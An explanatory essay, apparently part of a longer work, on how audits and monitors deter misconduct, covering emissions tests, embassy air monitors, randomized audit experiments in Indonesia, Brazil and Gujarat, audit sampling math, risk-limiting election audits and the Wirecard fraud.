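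A road test catches software that cleans the exhaust only when the car is on laboratory rollers. It also catches engines tuned to the laboratory's pattern of speeds, even if the car has no software to detect a test. Traffic, hills and weather vary from drive to drive, so a carmaker has to make the exhaust clean under a wide range of conditions.

But the European rules set limits on temperature, altitude and driving style for a valid test, and carmakers know them. An engine could run clean within those limits and pollute more on a very cold morning or during hard acceleration. Software might also recognize the test equipment, for example from its weight. If carmakers supply the test car themselves, they could prepare it specially, which is a reason to borrow cars from ordinary owners. A test of a new car can't show how much it will pollute after its filters wear out or its owner removes them.

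Roadside sensors can fill some of these gaps by measuring the exhaust of passing cars. They need no equipment on the car that its software could detect, and the driver may not know they are there. Each reading covers less than a second of driving, so one high value may only mean that the driver was accelerating. Many readings of the same model are much better evidence.

### Monitors on embassy grounds

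The American monitors in China met both conditions. They ran continuously, and no Chinese official could enter the embassy to adjust them. The embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings for fine particles in 2008. These readings were usually higher than the official figures, which made people doubt the government's data. That doubt contributed to the reforms that put China's own monitors online.

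Even a well-protected second monitor measures the air in only one part of a city. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs*, found statistically significant differences between the American monitors and those of local governments. These differences justify an investigation, but location alone could explain some of them. A sudden change in the difference, like the one when China automated its reporting, is better evidence of tampering because the monitors stay in the same places.

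The embassy monitors may also have reduced pollution. *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, by the air pollution research group CREA, describes a 2022 study that used satellite data for 466 cities, 50 of which had an American monitor. The study concluded that the monitors and the publication of their data had contributed to a fall in fine particles.

A foreign government can also stop measuring at any time. *404 Air Quality Data from U.S. Embassies Removed*, in Eos, reported that the United States took the data from about 80 embassies and consulates offline on 4 March 2025. *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (Lambert, 2026) describes a study suggesting that local pollution then rose by 24% to 33%. That is a surprisingly large effect for monitors whose owners could not penalize anyone, and it needs confirmation. If it is even partly right, publishing independent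 readings can put pressure on polluters without formal sanctions.

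## Field experiments on audits in Indonesia, Gujarat and Brazil

Comparing heavily audited places with lightly audited ones reveals little about deterrence. Governments often send auditors where they already suspect fraud, so audits can look useless even when they work. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who faces more audits, as they have in Indonesian villages and Brazilian towns. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they randomly varied how auditors work.

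### Six hundred village roads

In 2003, 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel so that people could use them in the rainy season. A national program financed by a World Bank loan gave each village about $8,800. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The team could steal by arranging for a supplier to bill for more gravel than it delivered, or by billing the project for work that villagers had done for free.

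The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what would happen if it checked all of them. Officials in 283 villages learned that auditors would certainly come, while the other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance. Olken made the announcement after the villages had settled their designs and budgets but before they bought any materials. He randomized by subdistrict rather than by village, because officials who saw auditors in the next village might have expected a visit too.

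To show that the threat of an audit was real, the agency audited one village in each selected subdistrict during construction. It audited all 283 villages after the roads were finished, and the auditors read their findings at public village meetings.

### Digging up the roads

Because most of the other villages had no audit, Olken could not use the auditors' findings to measure success. Instead, he sent separate teams of engineers and surveyors to every village to estimate what the road had actually cost.

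1. The engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimeters square, at random places in the road. They measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel and scaled these up to the road's full length and width.
2. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material from sources outside the village and used the median.
3. Workers described their wages and hours, and which tasks they had done without pay.

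Olken defined missing spending as ln *R* − ln *A*, where *R* is the amount the village reported and *A* the engineers' estimate. For small gaps, this is close to the missing share of the money. A village that reported $100 for every $76 it spent would have a gap of ln(100/76), or about 0.27, which Olken would report as 27%.

Some material is lost without theft, as when sand blows off a truck. To measure these losses, Olken's team built four test roads, each 60 meters long, and measured all the materials before using them. Engineers then measured the finished roads as they would in the villages. The team had used 1.2 times as much rock as the engineers found, and 1.75 times as much gravel. Some of the gravel had probably slipped between the rocks, where the engineers counted it as sand. Olken used these ratios to correct the village estimates. If the ratios are wrong, the estimates of missing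 spending are wrong in every village, but the estimated difference between the two groups of villages should be roughly right.

Nobody told the villagers about the engineers until the engineers arrived, so the teams could not have built their roads to pass this test. Olken had to drop about 12% of the villages, including some that had covered their roads with asphalt and refused to let anyone break it. Villages that were certain to be audited were no more likely to be dropped than the others.

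### What a certain audit changed

Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages with a 4% chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other small structures, the averages were 29.1% and 19.9%. In one version of the analysis, the reduction for roads was only 4.8 percentage points and not statistically significant, partly because that method in effect discarded about a quarter of the groups of villages he was comparing. The same method gave a reduction of 9 points when he included the small structures. Olken's overall estimate is a reduction of about eight points, or 30% of what would otherwise have gone missing.

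The whole reduction came from quantities. Teams rarely inflated prices, even when an audit was not guaranteed. An auditor can check a price by asking another supplier, but it is much harder to check how much gravel lies under a finished road.

Villages already audited once during construction had about as much money missing as villages still waiting for their first audit. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

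Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Stolen materials also cost a village more than their price, because a thinner road wears out sooner. Olken estimated that each dollar of stolen material cost the village $3.41 in lost use of the road. He calculated a net benefit of about $245 per village after including this loss, the villagers' time, the economic cost of raising taxes, and the officials' lost income, which he counted as a cost.

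### Why so much was still missing

Villages that knew auditors were coming still could not account for almost a fifth of their spending. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of these villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger correctly, 38% had not followed the bidding rules, and 17% lacked receipts for some purchases. In one case, the auditors could not verify a purchase of 300 sacks of cement without a receipt. Someone might have invented the purchase to steal the money or just lost the receipt, so the finding was not enough to convict anyone.

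Prosecutors rarely charged village officials. More often, officials caught stealing had to return the money in public, which could be humiliating but was much milder than prison.

Bribery does not seem to explain the weak findings. Villages that got better marks from the auditors for their paperwork had less money missing by the engineers' estimate, which would be unlikely if teams could buy good marks. However, the auditors' marks for the road's physical condition did not predict how much was missing. The auditors might have found stronger evidence if they had dug holes, as the engineers did.

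### Jobs for relatives

The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not check whom the team had hired. In villages facing a certain audit, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the project, and relatives of the project's head became 14 points more likely. These are large increases, given that 30% of the households surveyed had such a job.

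Officials may have switched from stealing money to giving relatives jobs as favors, which the auditors would not notice. Or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work under scrutiny. Olken tested the second explanation by looking at villagers with many social connections, whom officials might also have trusted, and found no significant increase in jobs for them. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He considered this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Even if the jobs were favors, a village probably loses less when an official's relative is hired than when building materials are never delivered.

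### Asking the villagers

Audits require outsiders, so Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. The project team had to explain its spending at village meetings, but people in Java rarely attend them without an invitation, and the village head normally decided whom to invite. In some randomly chosen villages, Olken's staff had 300 or 500 invitations distributed. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a staff member read out a summary of the answers at the meeting.

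The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither version reduced total missing spending by an amount distinguishable from zero (the estimated reductions were between 1.5 and 3 percentage points). Invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 points, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Workers have a strong reason to complain when they discover that the team has stolen their wages, whereas a thin layer of gravel harms each villager only a little, so each can leave the complaining to someone else.

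The comment forms worked only if they bypassed the village government. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schoolchildren took the forms home, but did not fall when neighborhood heads handed them out. The forms distributed by the heads were nonetheless more favorable, apparently because the heads had given them to people who would praise the project. Villagers' opinions served as a sensor, and distributing the forms through the heads let the people under scrutiny choose which opinions were recorded.

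### Raising the audit risk in Brazil from 5% to 25%

Olken compared only two audit probabilities, 4% and 100%, so he could not test his suspicion that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit. If it did, each audit would be more cost-effective.

Brazil provides evidence on intermediate audit probabilities. In 2003, its federal government began auditing how municipalities spent federal funds, choosing them by public lottery with the machinery of the national money lottery. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) describe an experiment they designed with the federal audit agency. In May 2009, the agency picked 120 municipalities at random and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Mayors of the 120 therefore faced a 25% risk of an audit over the year, compared with about 5% elsewhere.

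The researchers compared the 30 municipalities with up to 90 others that the agency audited at about the same time. The higher audit risk applied to all local activities, but only one of the three that the researchers studied clearly changed.

| Activity | Problems at about 5% audit risk | Effect of 25% audit risk | Evidence available to auditors | Main legal or administrative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
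| Buying goods and services | 32% of purchases showed signs of corruption | Down 12 to 15 percentage points | Records of every step of a purchase | Prison, fines and job loss |
| Basic health care | 63% of households said the clinic was often closed when it should have been open | None detected | Patients' accounts, which staff can dispute | Job loss |
| Cash benefits for poor families | 14% of families received the wrong amount for their income | None detected | Home visits and school records | Loss of the benefit |

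Benefit fraud was already fairly rare, perhaps because neighbors and program staff can easily see how many children a family has. Health workers were often absent, but auditors had little chance of proving it. Officials who bought goods had to keep records that prosecutors could use against them. Corruption fell most in purchases where these officials could restrict who could bid. It hardly changed in open auctions, where it had been less common.

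The result for health care is less certain than the one for purchasing. The data are compatible with anything from a 21-point improvement to a 21-point deterioration in whether health workers made their required monthly home visits. The agency also sent its warning letter only to the mayors, so clinic staff may not have known that the risk of an audit had risen.

The purchasing result has a different weakness because Zamboni and Litschig had no engineers to dig up the roads and relied on the findings of the same auditors whose visits were supposed to deter corruption. Officials who expected an audit might have hidden their corruption better. The researchers therefore looked separately at violations that are almost impossible to hide, such as restricting the bidding on a purchase large enough to require an open auction, and found that these fell too. Officials may still have moved their corruption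 to state or local funds, which the federal auditors did not examine, although the researchers found no change in overall spending patterns.

The mayors knew when the audits would take place, but they could not escape scrutiny by behaving well for a few days, because the auditors examined records going back a year or more. Advance notice was more useful to the polluters who knew when an American air monitor would run.

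In Brazil, raising audit risk by 20 percentage points cut the share of corrupt purchases by nearly half, while in Java, raising it by 96 points cut missing spending by less than a third. This fits Olken's guess that the first few audits deter the most. But the two studies measured different kinds of misconduct, and Brazilian officials had more to fear from an audit, so the results can't be treated as measurements of the same relationship between audit risk and misconduct.

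The experiment required 24 more audits than usual, at about $50,000 each. Zamboni and Litschig roughly estimate that the experiment kept about $60 million out of corrupt deals. Even if officials would have stolen or wasted only a tenth of that, the savings would have been five times the cost of the extra audits.

### What mayors learn from earlier audits

The 2009 announcement gave mayors a definite probability of being audited, which most mayors have to guess. The government held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, and the chance of an audit during a four-year term ranged from about 9% in one state to 26% in another. A mayor whose town has already been audited may think another audit is more likely.

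*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that the lottery had picked before with those it had picked for the first time. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed forms. The 8% is the effect of having been audited, not of a known increase in the probability of an audit, so it can't be compared directly with the other Brazilian result.

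This estimate is also probably too low, because news of an audit can deter corruption by mayors elsewhere. In towns with a local AM radio station, corruption was 7.5% lower for each neighboring municipality that had already been audited. The researchers found no such effect in towns without local media.

Avis and colleagues used a model in the tradition of Becker to estimate why the audits worked. A mayor chooses an amount of corruption, *e*. The probability of legal action is π*e*, and legal action costs the mayor *b*₀ + *b*₁*e*, so that larger thefts bring larger penalties. A mayor who can't run again, and therefore has no voters to worry about, maximizes

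*e* − π*e*(*b*₀ + *b*₁*e*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*e* = (1 − *b*₀π) / (2*b*₁π),

which falls as π rises. The model sets π = γ₀ + γ₁*q*, where *q* is the probability of an audit as the mayor sees it. The term γ₁ measures how much an audit adds to the risk of legal action, and γ₀ is the risk without one. If γ₁ were zero, audits would not deter this mayor at all, however frequent they were.

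The researchers estimated that an audit makes legal action about 21% more likely, close to the 20% they found in records of police operations and convictions. They then simulated raising the audit probability by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it. In the simulation, corruption fell by 14.6% among first-term mayors, who also had reelection to worry about, and by 9.3% among second-term mayors. These figures depend on assumptions about how confident mayors were in their first guess at the probability.

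### Auditors who work for the polluter

The Indonesian and Brazilian auditors worked for the national government and had no need to please the people they checked. Many auditors do need to, including those in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who reported their pollution to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client to a more lenient competitor.

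Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, much as Chinese cities had reported air pollution just below their own limit. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did, so they failed to report at least 88% of violations.

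In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed how a randomly chosen group of factories was audited. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The researchers achieved this modest improvement by changing the auditors' incentives, without tightening the limits.

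Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Central payment alone might have made auditors honest, or they might have kept copying down convenient numbers until someone checked their work. The accuracy payments came later, but by then the auditors had also had a year to get used to the other rules. A regulator that adopts only the cheapest part of the package can't count on the same results.

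### More inspections chosen at random

The same four economists later tested whether Gujarat's regulator should inspect factories more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes the experiment, which doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to choose the additional inspections at random instead of deciding where to send its staff.

Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator targeted itself, because its staff had some idea which factories were the worst. Using a model of how the regulator chose its targets, the economists estimated that targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

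Random checks can still be useful. The repeat measurements in the earlier experiment were random, so there was no factory where auditors could lie without risking detection. Targeting also requires useful prior information and a trustworthy inspector, because an official who chooses which factories to inspect can use that power to spare some of them. Developers who audit AI models during training face a similar choice between random and targeted checks.

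### Probability, proof and consequences

A higher audit probability changed behavior most where an audit could produce proof of wrongdoing and someone was likely to act on it. The deterrence condition therefore depends on the audit probability, *p*, multiplied by *d*, the chance that an audit leads to a sanction.

In Java, the probability of an audit, *p*, rose 25-fold. But if the chance that an audit led to a sanction, *d*, was only 5%, for example, a village team certain to be audited faced the same risk of a sanction as a team with a 5% chance of an audit that always led to one.

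The experiments in Gujarat varied *d* and *p* in turn. The new rules for auditors made each report more reliable, which raised *d*, and factories cut their emissions. Additional inspections raised *p* but had little effect. The comparison is imperfect because the inspections were also badly targeted, but it suggests that a regulator with unreliable audits should improve them before paying for more.

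Olken found some evidence that the sanction matters too. In villages that were certain to be audited and whose head faced election within two years, missing spending was only about 6%. These heads had the same auditors as other heads but had more to lose when the findings were read to a meeting of voters. The estimate comes from a subset of the villages, and heads about to face an election may differ in other ways.

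In Brazil, audits seem to have reduced corruption mainly by making mayors fear legal action. Avis and colleagues attributed 72% of the reduction to this fear, 28% to the fear of losing an election, and almost none to voters replacing corrupt mayors with honest ones. The exact split depends on their model, because their direct comparisons between groups of mayors were too imprecise to separate these effects.

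Other officials who can steal from a municipality may have less to fear from audits than mayors do. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior officials kept their posts after the Brazilian audits, even when the auditors had strong evidence of corruption.

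## Sample sizes and sources in financial and election audits

The Indonesian government could send auditors to every village, but nobody can trace every invoice in a large company, and few officials want to recount millions of ballots by hand. So auditors of companies and elections usually check a random sample, and they can calculate how large it has to be. The calculation assumes that each check reveals the truth about a case, an assumption that failed for years at Wirecard, a German payments company.

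### The chance of hitting a false case

Suppose a share *f* of all cases is false. A case picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent picks are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of hitting at least one false case is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For this to be at least 95%, (1 − *f*)ⁿ can be no more than 0.05, so the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

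To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false case, an auditor needs 59 random checks if 5% of cases are false, 299 if 1% are false, and 2,995 if 0.1% are false. If *f* is the fraction of false cases, the number of checks is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up. This is about 3/*f* when *f* is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is about −*f*. Accountants have used this kind of reasoning since 1933, when Lewis Carman published the first probability model for audit samples, according to a bibliography from National Academies Press.

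An auditor who makes 299 checks and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that every case is genuine. A clean sample would be unlikely if 1% of cases were false, but it would occur about 74% of the time if 0.1% were false.

The formula also assumes that checking a false case always reveals that it is false. If a check does so only with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one false case is 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. If *f* is 1% and *d* is 50%, the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299, and if *d* is zero, no number of checks is enough.

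Auditors must also choose cases at random. ACCA's *Audit sampling*, a guide from an international accountancy body, lists five main methods that auditors use, and two of them are not random. In haphazard selection, the auditor picks cases without following any system, and may avoid the files that are hardest to find. In block selection, the auditor takes a run of neighboring cases, such as all the invoices from one week. If the auditor takes the same week every year, the company can make sure that week's invoices are in order.

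### Why the number of cases hardly matters

The formula doesn't include the total number of cases because the chance that a random pick is false depends only on the share of false cases, which can be the same in a small company and a large one.

The formula is slightly too pessimistic because it allows the same case to come up twice. Auditors normally check different cases, so each genuine case they remove leaves the false ones as a larger share of the rest. If *K* of *N* cases are false, the chance that *n* different picks miss all of them is

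(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1).

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a false case.

| Total cases | Checks if 1% are false | Checks if exactly one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 950,000 |

If 1% of cases are false, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one needs only five more checks for a million cases than for 10,000. But if exactly one case is false, the chance of finding it is the fraction of cases checked, *n*/*N*, so the auditor has to check 95% of them. A sample of 299 from 10,000 cases would find it only 3% of the time.

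Random sampling is better at finding repeated misconduct than rare events. If a supplier pads one invoice in twenty, a random sample of 100 of its invoices will almost certainly include a padded one. If an employee forges only one payment, a sample will probably miss it. When a single false record of some type could do great harm, auditors need to check every record of that type, or at least give those records a higher chance of selection.

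### Sampling by value

Financial auditors often care more about how much money is misstated than about how many invoices are false. *Monetary-unit sampling* gives each euro in a ledger the same chance of selection, and the auditor checks the whole invoice that contains a selected euro. An invoice for €10,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one for €1,000.

Take a ledger of eight invoices that add up to €100,000, from which an auditor wants to make four selections.

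| Invoice | Amount | Position in the ledger | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €6,000 | 1–6,000 | 24% |
| 2 | €28,000 | 6,001–34,000 | 100% |
| 3 | €1,000 | 34,001–35,000 | 4% |
| 4 | €12,000 | 35,001–47,000 | 48% |
| 5 | €3,000 | 47,001–50,000 | 12% |
| 6 | €35,000 | 50,001–85,000 | 100% |
| 7 | €5,000 | 85,001–90,000 | 20% |
| 8 | €10,000 | 90,001–100,000 | 40% |

1. The auditor divides the total by the number of selections, which gives an interval of €25,000.
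2. The auditor picks a random starting point between 1 and 25,000, for example 17,000.
3. Adding the interval repeatedly gives euros number 17,000, 42,000, 67,000 and 92,000.
4. These belong to invoices 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the auditor checks those four.

The four invoices contain €85,000 of the €100,000. Four invoices picked with equal chances would contain €50,000 on average.

Suppose the auditor finds that invoice 4 should have been for €9,000, so the ledger overstates it by 25%. The selected euro represents an interval of €25,000, so the auditor estimates that the interval is also overstated by 25%, or €6,250. The auditor doesn't need to project errors from invoices larger than the interval, because all of them are certain to be checked.

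With this method, *f* in the detection formula is the share of the money that is false. Suppose a ledger has 10,000 invoices worth €100 million in total, including one fake for €1 million. A sample of 299 invoices picked with equal chances would include the fake 3% of the time. With 299 selections by value, the interval between selections is about €334,000, so the auditor is certain to select the €1 million fake. Splitting it into a thousand small fakes helps a fraudster little, because 1% of the money is still false and the auditor has about a 95% chance of selecting at least one of them.

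The method is much worse at detecting amounts that are too low. An invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value has a tenth of the chance of being selected, and a debt left out of the ledger cannot be selected at all. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, recommends the method when few items are wrong and the errors are more likely to be overstatements. To find hidden debts, auditors have to start from records outside the ledger, such as suppliers' accounts.

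### A sample that grows until the evidence is strong enough

Election officials, by contrast, use stored paper ballots to check whether the machine count led them to announce the right winner. A few miscounted ballots matter only if they change the result.

A *risk-limiting audit* either confirms the announced winner from a random sample of paper ballots or goes on to a full hand count, which corrects any error. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. With a 5% limit, if the announced winner really lost, the audit leads to a full hand count at least 95% of the time. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) defines the limit so that it holds for every possible true count, including a tie or a loss by a single vote. The risk limit differs from the share of confirmed winners who are wrong, which is far smaller if the machines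 are nearly always right.

In a *ballot-polling* audit, officials look only at the sampled ballots and don't need to know how the machine read each one. The most popular test, BRAVO, works as follows for a contest in which the machines reported 55% for the winner and 45% for the loser:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw one ballot at random and read it.
3. If it is for the announced winner, multiply the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. If it is for the loser, multiply by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9.
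4. If the score has reached 1/0.05, or 20, stop and confirm the winner. Otherwise, draw another ballot.
5. If the score stays low, officials can give up at any point and count every ballot by hand.

The score is a likelihood ratio. A score of 20 means the ballots drawn so far are 20 times as likely under the announced vote shares as under a tie.

If the announced winner did not win, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. In an exact tie, each draw multiplies the score by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so the score stays the same on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1, plays fair games and can't go into debt. The gambler's chance of reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the games would pay out more than €1 on average. If the announced winner actually lost, each draw lowers the score on average, and the chance of reaching 20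 is smaller still.

*A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) gives the general form of this argument, which holds no matter how often officials check the score. If officials instead repeated an ordinary significance test after every ballot, they would eventually confirm a tied contest by luck.

### About 600 ballots for a ten-point lead

If the announced 55 to 45 result is right, each ballot changes the logarithm of the score by an average of

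0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050.

The score has to reach 20, whose logarithm is about 3.00. The expected sample is therefore about 3.00/0.0050, or 600 ballots. A sample of 600 that split 330 to 270 would give a score of 20.2.

For other margins, the expected sample is roughly 2 ln(1/*α*)/*m*² ballots, where *α* is the risk limit and *m* is the winner's lead as a share of the votes. At a 5% risk limit, a five-point lead requires about 2,400 ballots, the figure given in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), and a one-point lead requires about 60,000.

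The size of the electorate again hardly affects the sample size needed. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reports that Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026. The contests included a Senate race that the winner led by 12 points, or about 1.19 million votes. To confirm a lead of that size at a 5% risk limit, BRAVO would need an average of about 420 ballots out of roughly ten million. Sixteen states already use such audits, according to Texas officials.

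Some audits need many more ballots than the average. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* suggests a first sample of two to four times the average, which has about a 90% chance of being enough. Officials can't fetch ballots from storage one at a time, so they draw them in rounds. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) presents a test that lets them choose the size of each round as they go, and describes its use by Rhode Island's Board of Elections.

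BRAVO can also require a full count when the reported winner did win. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a contest with 50,000 ballots in which the machines report 70% to 30% but the true result is 60% to 40%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.4, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.6. Since 60% of ballots are for the winner, the logarithm of the score changes on average by 0.6 × ln 1.4 + 0.4 × ln 0.6, or about −0.002, per ballot. The score therefore tends to fall, and officials will probably end up counting all 50,000 ballots. The hand count would not change the winner, but a ten-point error in the reported shares probably justifies one.

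### Paper, commitment and dice

These guarantees depend on a trustworthy paper record. Fryklund's guide for the Carter Center and *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), from the election support organization IFES, both require paper ballots that officials have protected since the vote. Officials also need a *ballot manifest*, a list of how many ballots each container holds. If someone leaves a box off the manifest, auditors cannot draw its ballots, much as they cannot select a debt missing from a ledger.

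Officials must also publish their results before auditors randomly select which batches of ballots to check. Many audits compare the machine count for a batch with a hand count of the same batch. If officials could still change the machine counts after learning which batches were selected, someone could correct any false counts in those batches and leave false counts in the others.

The random selection has to be unpredictable and public. If a cheat knows in advance which batches auditors will check, the audit does not protect the others. An official who draws the sample in private can keep drawing until a convenient one comes up. Officials therefore generate a random number, called a seed, in front of witnesses. A published computer program turns the seed into a list of ballots or batches, and anyone can run the program again to check the list. In November 2026, randomly picked state employees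 in Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start that state's audit, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

### A million ballots in Georgia

The Georgia audit took less than a week and covered 20 contests, including every congressional race. Auditors hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Some ballots counted toward several contests, so the auditors made 1,539,171 comparisons. The hand counts matched the reported results in 99.98% of them, and the audit confirmed the winners at a 5% risk limit. The remaining 0.02% is about 300 votes, few enough that hand-counting mistakes could explain them.

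The sample was so much larger than 600 ballots partly because Georgia checked whole batches, which averaged 1,750 ballots each. An error or fraud can affect every ballot in one batch and none in the next, so counting 1,750 ballots from one batch provides much less information than counting 1,750 from all over the state. Similarly, nine AI judges with shared errors provided little more information than two independent ones.

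Critics object to the cost. Officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards in Georgia's 2022 audit, but the statistician Philip Stark calculated that they could have reached the same conclusion with about 1,300. Stark (2023) proposed a method called ONEAudit that would let officials check individual cards even where the machines report results only for whole batches.

Others object that election officials are checking themselves. Clive Griffiths of the Election Truth Alliance, a campaign group that disputes the quality of the 2024 audits in American swing states, wrote in *Auditing the Audits* (2026) that in most places the officials who run an election also certify it. He wants elections to have independent auditors, as listed companies do, but concedes that Enron, Parmalat and Wirecard all collapsed despite having them. Public dice rolls and published results answer part of the objection,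 because they let an outsider verify the choice of ballots without trusting the officials, but they don't let an outsider verify that nobody opened the boxes before the count.

The main criticism is that such an audit can confirm only that the machines counted the paper correctly. If a fault makes a touchscreen machine print the wrong name on some ballots and voters don't notice, the machine count and the hand count will agree on the wrong result. The paper is then a common cause of error in both counts, so drawing more ballots can't reveal it.

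### How Wirecard's bank balances reached its auditor

On 22 June 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The company had reported large revenues from partner firms that processed card payments for it in countries where it had no license. It had also reported that a trustee held much of the money for it in escrow accounts in Asia.

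Any sample chosen by value would have included accounts of this size, and Wirecard's auditor, EY, did ask about them. Auditors normally confirm a bank balance in four steps:

1. The auditor, rather than the company, chooses which accounts to check.
2. The auditor finds out the bank's address independently and writes to the bank.
3. The bank looks up the balance in its own records and replies directly to the auditor.
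4. The auditor compares the reply with the company's books.

The company can defeat the check if it handles any of these steps. Fortune (2020) reported that Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, gave its auditors an address for a confirmation request, but the address was actually that of one of Parmalat's own lawyers.

Wirecard's trustee, a small Singapore firm called Citadelle, supposedly kept the company's money at the Singapore bank OCBC. But from 2016 to 2018, EY did not ask OCBC whether the money was there, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. A person briefed on the matter said the trustee had no escrow account at OCBC, so asking the bank might have exposed the fraud.

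EY nearly uncovered the fraud at Wirecard in March 2016, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). EY had asked Citadelle for the balances of all Wirecard companies, and Citadelle's director replied that he held none of their money. When EY asked Wirecard to explain, Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the reply referred only to "direct cash" and that another confirmation would follow. On the same day, Citadelle confirmed that it was holding €150 million.

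Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, had sent the director draft wording for the new letters, according to court documents described in Alkhatib's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (2025). The director put the wording on his firm's letterhead and e-mailed the letters to EY. EY had therefore received a true answer and a false one from the same source, and had asked Wirecard, the company it was auditing, which one to believe.

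EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, and that even very thorough audits may miss such an elaborate fraud. But secrecy rules generally let customers consent to disclosure, so EY could have asked the trustee to authorize a reply from the bank. If the trustee had refused, EY would have had a reason not to approve the accounts.

### Documents that agreed because they came from one source

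In October 2019, after newspaper reports of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG looked for proof that partners had paid about €1 billion into the escrow accounts from 2016 to 2018. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the firm received letters from the trustee but no bank statements.

KPMG found that every quarter, Wirecard's accountants had taken the new escrow balance from the trustee's latest letter and entered the difference as one sum, instead of recording individual payments into the accounts. The ledger therefore agreed exactly with the trustee's letters, and would have done so whatever number the trustee had written.

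Other evidence had similar weaknesses. KPMG received almost all the company's documents as electronic copies that it could not authenticate. Wirecard's subsidiaries supplied minutes of meetings with screenshots from the partners' systems to show that they had checked the partners' transaction figures. KPMG also compared more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 with the partners' statements and found differences of at most 0.017%. Georgia's machine and hand counts agreed about as closely, but auditors there had the paper ballots. KPMG was comparing records from Wirecard with statements from partners whose business was itself in doubt.

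Late in 2019, the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, under a new trustee recommended by the old one. KPMG saw copies of bank statements and scans of letters from both banks confirming that the money belonged to Wirecard. An employee at one branch told KPMG's investigators the same thing in person. KPMG wanted direct answers from the departments that normally handle such requests but never received them. In June 2020 the banks told EY that the documents were spurious and the accounts did not exist.

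In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard maintained that its revenues had passed verification by normal audit standards. As proof, it pointed to the quantity of documents, which included contracts, invoices, statements and balance confirmations.

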